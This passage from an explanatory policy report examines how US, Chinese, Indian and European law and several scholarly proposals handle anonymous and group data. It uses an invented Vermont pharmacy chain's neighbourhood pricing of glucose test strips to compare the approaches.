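The companies settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. It bars them from selling or using sensitive location data, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. They also had to delete their old location data and the products they had built from it. This remedy is unusually strong, because deleting only the records would have let the companies keep what they had learned from them. But they could keep old data if they deidentified it, so the deletion requirement still depended on whether the data was identifiable.

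The commissioners disagreed about the charge of selling inferences about people. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair the following month, did not support it, though he supported the case against selling people's locations without their consent. He argued that the law does not restrict what a company concludes from data it obtained lawfully. On that view, the FTC could do little about a company that learned a pattern from willing volunteers and applied it to Anna's lawfully collected purchases.

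The FTC's power is therefore broad but unpredictable, because its use depends on who runs the agency and which cases they choose. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and it has no authority over banks or police forces.

### Testing New York's pricing law on group data

Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" and appear next to the price. The state's attorney general questioned Instacart about this law. A federal court rejected a claim that the requirement violated businesses' freedom of speech, because the notice was "plainly factual", according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*.

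New York's law, reproduced in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, defines personal data as data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. The duty applies when a business announces a price using data "specific to such consumer". The law firm Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* also describes the law as covering prices set with consumer-specific data.

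Whether a price based on group data needs a notice therefore depends on how it reaches the customer. Suppose the shop uses anonymous sales totals to choose its prices for test strips in New York:

- **One price for the whole state.** The shop uses nothing about the individual customer, so it doesn't have to display the notice, however much it has learned from other people's purchases.
- **A different price in each district.** A customer who walks into a branch sees the local price, and no notice is necessary. If she orders online and the software uses her home address to select her district's price, it has used data specific to her, so the notice is probably necessary.
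- **A random price test.** If the software picks a price at random for each visit, it uses no personal data. If it uses her account number to make sure she always sees the same price, the law's wording seems to cover it, although the number reveals nothing about what she would pay.

The statute does not settle the harder versions of these cases. It also shows that the use of personal data is a poor guide to harm. The same group totals could produce the same $30 price in each case, but only some of the customers who paid it would see a notice.

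Customers cannot tell from the notice which data the business used or whether other people paid less. The law also exempts insurers and many financial institutions, so it would not help Mr S, whose insurer charges him more because he smokes. Businesses risk little by ignoring the first complaint, because the attorney general must send a warning and allow time to fix the problem before going to court. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation, without proof that anyone was harmed.

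Other new state laws regulate pricing software through competition law, as the RealPage case did. Since January 2026, California has banned businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. The ban covers algorithms that use competitors' data, whether or not the data is public or identifies any customer. Since December 2025, New York has banned software that coordinates rents among competing landlords.

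These competition laws apply to prices based entirely on group data, but only if several businesses are involved. A shop that uses its own customers' anonymous totals to set a single statewide price falls outside both these laws and New York's disclosure law.

### Volume thresholds for data going abroad

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts the flow of Americans' data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to companies and people closely connected to them. It applies once the data passes a set volume, even if a company has anonymised, pseudonymised, deidentified or encrypted it.

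| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Certain other biological data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data, including card purchases | 10,000 people |
| Certain combinations of names, device codes and other identifiers | 100,000 people |

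The thresholds are lowest for the most sensitive data. They apply to the total across all transactions between the same two parties over 12 months, so an American broker could not avoid the rule by selling a Chinese company the locations of 600 phones in March and another 600 in August. If a file combines several types of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies.

Above the threshold, a broker may not sell the data to buyers in the listed countries. If it sells to buyers elsewhere abroad, it must forbid them to pass the data on to those countries. A company can use a supplier or employ people covered by the rule, but must follow security requirements that restrict their access. The rule covers any amount of data on locations near certain sensitive government sites, and any amount of data marketed as being about government staff, because even a few such records could help a spy.

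The rule exists partly because a foreign government may be able to re-identify people by combining an anonymous file with other data, including stolen records. The presidential order of February 2024 on which the rule is based warned that advanced technology makes this easier. The earlier study of card payments, in which a few purchases singled out most people, supports this concern. A file of the same size about Americans would be more than a hundred times the rule's threshold for financial data.

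The order also cited the risk that hostile countries could use bulk data to develop AI and find patterns useful for espionage or influence, a risk that exists even if no one is re-identified.

European regulators also count foreign intelligence agencies among possible attackers, but they assess whether identification is realistic for each dataset. The American rule uses a fixed threshold, so no one has to guess what a secret agency knows. This is cruder, since it may block a harmless file of 1,001 phones and allow a revealing one of 999, but companies can tell in advance whether the rule applies.

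The rule does not restrict sales between American companies, so a broker that may not sell a file to a Chinese insurer can still sell it to an American one if other laws allow it. The rule is aimed at collections of records, and its wording leaves unclear whether it covers anonymous group totals.

### China's important data

Chinese privacy law covers information about identifiable people and excludes anonymised information, much as European law does. China also regulates "important data", which it defines by the damage its misuse could do.

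China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires the authorities to classify data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that could result if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or illegally obtained or used it. Regulations in force since January 2025 define important data as data whose misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Data may qualify because of the field, group or region it concerns, or because it is precise or extensive enough.

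Rules for the car industry treat some aggregate behavioural data as important data, including the flow of people and vehicles around military areas and certain government offices. If a navigation company counts how many cars enter a military base each half-hour, the counts identify no driver, but a sudden rise at night could reveal that the army is preparing to move.

An organisation that holds important data must appoint someone responsible for its security, assess the risks regularly and report to the authorities. It must also pass a government security assessment before sending the data abroad. When sending data abroad, companies need not treat it as important unless the authorities have notified them or publicly declared that it is. This makes the rule easier to follow but leaves the government to decide which consequences matter.

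The category protects the state and the public as a whole, not the individuals or small groups a decision system affects. Under a 2024 national standard, data that affects only a single organisation or individual citizens generally doesn't count. The definition also concerns data that someone leaks or uses illegally. If a company lawfully used its own anonymous sales data to raise prices, the data would not fall under the definition merely because customers paid more.

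Since 2022, China has banned companies from using algorithms to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on consumers' preferences and buying habits. The ban applies to unequal treatment, so it would not cover a higher price for everyone.

### India's proposal for community rights

India came closest to giving groups their own rights over anonymous data. In 2019 its government set up an expert committee, led by the Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan, to decide how to govern non-personal data. The term covered anonymised data about people as well as data that was never about people, such as weather records.

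In reports published in 2020 and early 2021, the committee proposed that communities should have the right to benefit from data about them and to limit the harm that others could do with it. It defined a community as any group of people with common interests who dealt with one another socially or economically. A public body or nonprofit organisation would act as the community's trustee, looking after valuable datasets and requesting the necessary data from companies. A new regulator would settle disputes.

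Suppose a ride-hailing company held anonymous records of journeys in a poor district of Mumbai. A trustee might have obtained data from the company to help plan bus routes, and might have complained to the regulator if someone used the data to police residents more harshly. Residents would not have had to show that anyone could identify them.

The committee also recognised that anonymisation can fail and that people may object to it. It first suggested that companies get consent before anonymising someone's data, and later suggested letting people opt out. Either rule would have given individuals some control just before their data left the protection of privacy law.

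The proposal had two weaknesses. Its definition of a community was so broad that several trustees could claim to speak for the same people. Even within one community, such as the residents of the Mumbai district, people might disagree about whether more policing was harmful. The proposal also combined protection from harm with a plan to make private companies share valuable data, partly to help new businesses compete. Companies had reason to oppose the sharing even if they accepted the protection.

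A parliamentary committee recommended in 2021 that India's data protection bill also cover non-personal data. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and published a draft policy under which companies could share anonymised data voluntarily. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, covers only data about identifiable individuals and gives communities no rights.

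## Proposals for regulating data about people who cannot be identified

India dropped its plan for community rights, but scholars have proposed other ways to regulate data about people who cannot be identified. The proposals apply at different stages, from collecting the data to using it in a decision. They also differ in who could enforce them and what useful work they would hinder.

Suppose a chain of shops in Vermont tries raising the price of a pack of glucose test strips from $24 to $27. It counts the packs each branch sells, without recording who buys them. One branch is in Eastfield, an invented neighbourhood where many residents have no car and the nearest competing shop is far away. Monthly sales there fall from 1,000 packs to 960, but income from the strips rises from $24,000 to $25,920. At a similar branch elsewhere, sales fall from 1,000 packs to 800 and income falls to $21,600.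 The chain therefore keeps the higher price only in Eastfield. Residents pay an extra $2,880 a month, and some may test their blood less often.

The chain has inferred nothing about any one customer and charges everyone in the branch the same, so most of the laws described so far don't apply.

### A category that includes anonymous data

Pałka would begin by changing which data lawmakers regard as risky. "Data about humans" means any information about people, as individuals or as members of groups, whether or not anyone can identify them. It includes anonymous shopping histories, and so would cover the Eastfield sales. It excludes records of how long a machine lasts or how much power it uses, unless someone could use them to learn how people behave.

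The category covers every stage from collection to decision but imposes no duties. Pałka offers it as a way of thinking that does not have to be written into law, and opposes a general regulation on data about humans. Rules suited to personalised advertising could be excessive for a website that counts its visitors to decide how many servers it needs. Pałka thinks the GDPR already has this problem, because a university that wants to start a mailing list has to do a lot of paperwork, while large companies can pay lawyers to find gaps.

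Where the goals are unclear, Pałka prefers updating the law one area at a time, such as consumer, employment and discrimination law. The courts and regulators in each area would enforce the new rules, and the burden on useful work would depend on how those rules were written. For Eastfield, lawmakers would have to decide whether to ban charging different people different prices in all cases or only in the worst ones, the kind of decision Pałka calls political.

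### Making companies justify their inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a right that applies when a company draws conclusions about people. It covers "high-risk" inferences, which either threaten someone's privacy or reputation or are hard to verify but affect an important decision. A bank's prediction that Sofia, the loan applicant in the earlier example, won't repay would qualify, because nobody can check it when the bank decides. Before using such an inference widely, a company would have to explain:

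- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Sofia could then challenge the prediction and offer more information. The bank would not have to change its mind, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to stay free to make their own judgments.

Researchers would lose little, since companies could still explore data and develop methods without justifying anything. The burden would fall on businesses such as lenders and insurers, which might argue that an explanation would reveal trade secrets.

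Data protection authorities could enforce the right, but the Court of Justice would first have to interpret data protection law more broadly. Wachter and Mittelstadt found that the Court had used this law to control the data going into a decision and left the quality of the decision to other laws. Its later rulings on credit scores entitle people to an explanation, but they don't require a company to prove in advance that its scores are reasonable.

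Germany had similar rules for credit scoring, which took effect in 2010 and are no longer in force. Lenders had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data. They could not base a prediction solely on someone's address, and they had to tell people if they used the address at all.

Wachter and Mittelstadt want better remedies when a company uses a model built from strangers' data to judge an identifiable person. They don't want to give people rights over anonymous data that nobody has applied to them. Their proposal would help Sofia, because the bank would have to defend its use of the anonymous loan file. But even that rule would not have helped in Eastfield, where the shelf price involves no prediction about a particular customer. If the chain also sold online and set each customer's price by address, it would be applying a prediction to an individual, and the proposed right might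 cover it.

### Keeping a model to its original purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, would intervene earlier, when someone trains a model or passes it on. They imagine psychiatric patients who let a university hospital use anonymised recordings of their voices to train a model that detects depression. The hospital could sell the model to an insurer, which could run it on recordings of applicants' phone calls. The hospital could also sell the patients' recordings for the insurer to train its own model. The GDPR would apply when the insurer assessed an applicant, but people who need insurance may feel they have to consent.

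Under the proposal, an organisation could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone who trained a model on anonymised data would have to find out those purposes. Developers would also have to consider how others might misuse the model. If they found a high-risk use, they would have to register the model in a public database. The EU's AI Office could then check that later uses matched the registered purpose.

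A developer would need permission to publish a registered model for anyone to download. The authority could instead require hosted access, in which outsiders send questions to the model but never receive a copy. This would let researchers test the model while its developer controlled who used it and why.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote about a draft of the AI Act, which required some developers to disclose why their data was first collected but did not require the new use to match that purpose. In a talk with the same title, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) still described the reuse of anonymised training data and trained models as outside the scope of the GDPR and the AI Act.

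The proposal's main advantage is that an authority could act before anyone was harmed. The patients can't follow the model from buyer to buyer, and the insurance applicants may not know it exists. The proposal's main weakness is that the organisation collecting the data chooses the purpose. Funta and Kohlenz write in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that businesses rarely collect purchase histories or loyalty card data expressly to train models, but often want to reuse them for that. A strict rule would therefore stop many existing pricing models. The Vermont chain could get round it in future by telling customers that it collects sales data partly to set prices.

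The chain may not need a model, since it compared sales before and after a price rise, which can be done on paper. A rule about trained models would not cover that comparison unless it also covered ordinary statistics, and it would then affect far more harmless work.

### Regulating by harm and risk

In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that privacy law should protect people in proportion to the harm and risk that a use of data creates. Many laws instead give extra protection to listed types of data, such as health or religion. Solove considers these lists arbitrary and easy to evade, because companies can often infer the same facts from ordinary data. A religious leader, for example, may want everyone to know their faith but not want to face discrimination for it. A rule against that discrimination would protect the leader without keeping their faith secret. Solove writes about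 laws on personal data, but the argument extends naturally to anonymous data.

In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) asked 400 students about 14 harms that might follow if AI inferred personal facts and used them to predict who would drop out of a course or make the best employee. The students expected inferences about creativity and motivation to cause biased decisions in education but not in hiring. This supports Solove's view that how data is used matters as well as the data itself. But women, older students and non-white students were generally more worried than others, so a regulator would have to decide whose view of harm to adopt. The study measured expected harms, which may differ from those that occur.

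Engelmann and Nissenbaum, who think scholars exaggerate what AI can infer, would keep the type of data as one consideration, alongside who shares it and for what purpose. The Eastfield case gives some support to both sides, because the harm comes from the price, but the type of product helps show how serious it is. A $3 price rise would matter less for chocolate than for test strips.

A consumer or privacy regulator could enforce a harm-based rule when a company uses data. In Eastfield, it could count the extra $2,880 a month and any missed blood tests, then ask whether higher costs at the branch justified the higher price. Low-risk research would face few restrictions. However, the regulator would first have to discover that the price was higher in Eastfield, and companies would find it harder to predict what was legal than under a fixed list.

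### Giving the public control

The proposals so far restrict what companies do with data, whereas Viljoen (2021) wants the people affected to have a say in why anyone collects it. In one example, two organisations could record every household's water use in a dry city. Watercorp, a company, might sell what it learned to advertisers and insurers, while Waterorg, the public water authority, would use the same data to share out water fairly during droughts.

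In Viljoen's example, a resident called Cate doesn't want Waterorg to use her data. Her refusal alone would barely protect her, but if many people refused, the drought plans would get worse for everyone, especially in the poorest districts, where shortages are most likely. Viljoen concludes that compulsory collection can be legitimate if public institutions represent everyone's interests when they set its purpose.

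A law could require companies to give national statistical offices access to their data. The German politician Andrea Nahles has suggested that a company's exclusive control of data should end after a fixed period, and that the data should then pass to a public body. Viljoen also suggests expanding statistical agencies and libraries, which already have strict rules on confidentiality and what data may be used for.

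Public institutions could give researchers better data. A government could also use that data to control people, so these institutions would need independence and legal limits. In Eastfield, a statistical office could reveal that residents paid more, but the chain would still have its own sales figures. To change the price, a public body would need power over how the chain used those figures.

People can also organise privately. In a data trust, trustees manage data or data rights that people have pooled, while members of a data cooperative run it themselves. Viljoen points out that private trusts usually represent only the people who supply the data, and not the other people who are judged by it. An Eastfield cooperative could not withhold the sales totals either, because the chain has to count its stock. It might do better to organise a boycott. If 72 more customers stopped buying the strips,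 the branch would earn less from the strips at $27 than it had at $24.

*Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Parliament, concludes that data trusts and cooperatives are not enough on their own. They are open to misuse without clear and enforceable public goals, and large technology companies outside Europe have used such arrangements to gain control of data's public value.

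### Hiding facts about a group

Attribute privacy is meant to hide a chosen fact about a whole group, such as how many people in a neighbourhood are ill, whereas differential privacy hides one person's record.

Hiding a fact about a group usually reduces accuracy far more than hiding one person does. Suppose the chain sells its sales figures to a supplier but wants to hide whether 960 or 800 of a branch's 1,000 customers accept the higher price. If each customer buys one pack a month and ε is 0.1, noise averaging 10 packs is enough to hide one person. Hiding a difference of 160 packs equally well requires 160 times as much noise, an average of 1,600 packs, which is more than the branch sells.

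Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. In a branch ten times as large, noise averaging 10 packs would still hide one customer and would distort the total proportionally less. But the difference between the two possible groups would grow to 1,600 packs, so hiding it would take noise averaging 16,000 packs.

Figures that reveal little about the hidden fact need less distortion. If the chain wanted to conceal how common diabetes was, it could publish sales of tin openers almost exactly but would have to distort sales of test strips. The chain would need to know in advance how each product's sales were related to diabetes, and the protection could fail if the chain was wrong about this.

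Attribute privacy applies when an organisation releases data or a model, and an auditor could check the software. It does not restrict an organisation that keeps exact figures for itself, as the Vermont chain does. It can also hide patterns that epidemiologists and people investigating discrimination need.

### The Eastfield price under each proposal

| Proposal | Stage it reaches | Who could enforce it | What the chain would have to do |
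|---|---|---|---|
| Data about humans | Every stage, but only through other laws | Courts and regulators in each area | Nothing until lawmakers update those laws |
| Right to reasonable inferences | Decisions about individuals | Data protection authorities | Nothing in the branch; perhaps justify prices based on online customers' addresses |
| Purpose limitation for models | Training, transfer and reuse | An authority such as the AI Office | If it used a trained model, show that it had collected the sales data to set prices |
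| Regulation by harm and risk | Use | A consumer or privacy regulator | Justify the price, or lower it if the harm is too great |
| Public data institutions | Collection, access and possibly use | The institution, under public control | Share its sales data and obey any limits on using it |
| Data trust or cooperative | Access to members' data | Trustees or members | Nothing, unless it needed the members' data or feared losing their custom |
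| Attribute privacy | Release of data or models | Auditors, if a law required it | Add noise to figures it sells; it could keep the price |
| Existing law | Mainly decisions | Courts, and consumer and competition authorities | Display the price honestly; defend it if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage |

### What research could lose

The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz argues that restricting anonymised data deprives researchers of material they need. Each person who withdraws their records becomes slightly safer, but if so many people withdraw that researchers can no longer study diseases or test policies, everyone loses. Public statistics and epidemiology depend on group data, and much of their value comes from answering questions that nobody had thought of when the data was collected.

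Investigators of unfairness also need group data. Suppose a tenth of the chain's customers are in Eastfield, and 60% of those customers are Black, compared with 10% elsewhere. Then 40% of the chain's Black customers pay the higher price, compared with about 5% of its other customers. An auditor can calculate this from neighbourhood statistics without knowing any individual's race. If using such statistics were banned, the price would stay the same, but auditors could no longer calculate which groups it affected.

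Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limits on reuse would help research, because patients may stop volunteering if insurers can buy what researchers learn from them. They would let researchers train models freely but bar the use of those models outside research. This is a good answer for studies that rely on volunteers, but it is less convincing for sales records or hospital bills, which organisations collect whether or not people trust researchers. During a food poisoning outbreak, researchers might need a model trained on supermarket sales, and they should not have to spend weeks proving why each supermarket collected its data.

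Viljoen agrees with Yakowitz that society needs data about whole populations, and would even make some collection compulsory, but wants democratic control over what the data is used for. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal largely avoids Yakowitz's objection because it applies to the widespread use of high-risk inferences, not to exploratory work. Yakowitz's argument is therefore much stronger against strict limits on reuse, and against adding noise that hides whole groups, than against rules about how a company may treat people.

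### A law that covers everything

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warns that if the definition of personal data covers everything, data protection becomes a "law of everything" that nobody can enforce. Pałka, whose category is even wider, admits that data on how long printers last partly reflects how often people use them, and that even the weather depends partly on human carbon emissions.

Pałka answers that the category imposes no duties, so it can be vague without making anyone break the law. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply to the general worry that inferences are only "economy class" personal data, meaning that people have weaker rights over them than over the information they supply themselves. This is a poor defence of their proposal, since they want to strengthen those rights. Their limit to high-risk inferences is a better answer, because it would let regulators ignore most data.

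The problem is harder for a public register of models. Suppose 100,000 organisations each registered one model, and each official could examine 200 a year. The authority would need 500 officials to examine every model once a year, and some models would change before they were examined. The authority could choose to examine only the riskiest models, but it would have to rely on developers to identify them.

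Lopez Solano and colleagues suggest sharing oversight with local governments and with associations in each sector. Many harms from AI are small and become visible only when complaints accumulate. A patients' group might hear from 50 people about the price of test strips long before a national regulator noticed the problem. Such groups would still need access to companies' data and someone able to analyse it.

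### Whether existing laws are enough

Another objection is that laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition may already cover the harmful uses. These laws can apply to anonymous data without a new legal category, as competition law did in the RealPage case.

Wachter and Mittelstadt accept part of this. They think it would be odd for a data protection authority to decide whether someone had passed an exam or deserved a residence permit, because other procedures exist for these disputes. But they argue that private companies are relatively free to assess people as they like, with few standards to follow. Lopez Solano and colleagues add that one platform may violate rights, build a monopoly and trade unfairly at the same time, and that its victims must pursue each wrong under a different law.

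Under existing law, whether Eastfield's residents have a claim against the chain would depend on details unrelated to the data. The chain displays its price openly and acts alone, so the residents' best hope is discrimination law, which might apply if the higher price fell mainly on Black customers. If Eastfield were ethnically mixed, residents would pay just as much but probably have no claim. New rules could close that gap without mentioning data, for example by limiting the price of essential medical supplies where customers have no alternative.

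A simple ban on neighbourhood prices could backfire. If the chain had to charge one price everywhere and more than about 56% of its customers lived in places like Eastfield, it would earn more from the strips by charging everyone $27. If Eastfield had only a tenth of its customers, the chain would earn more at $24, and Eastfield's residents would save $3 a pack.
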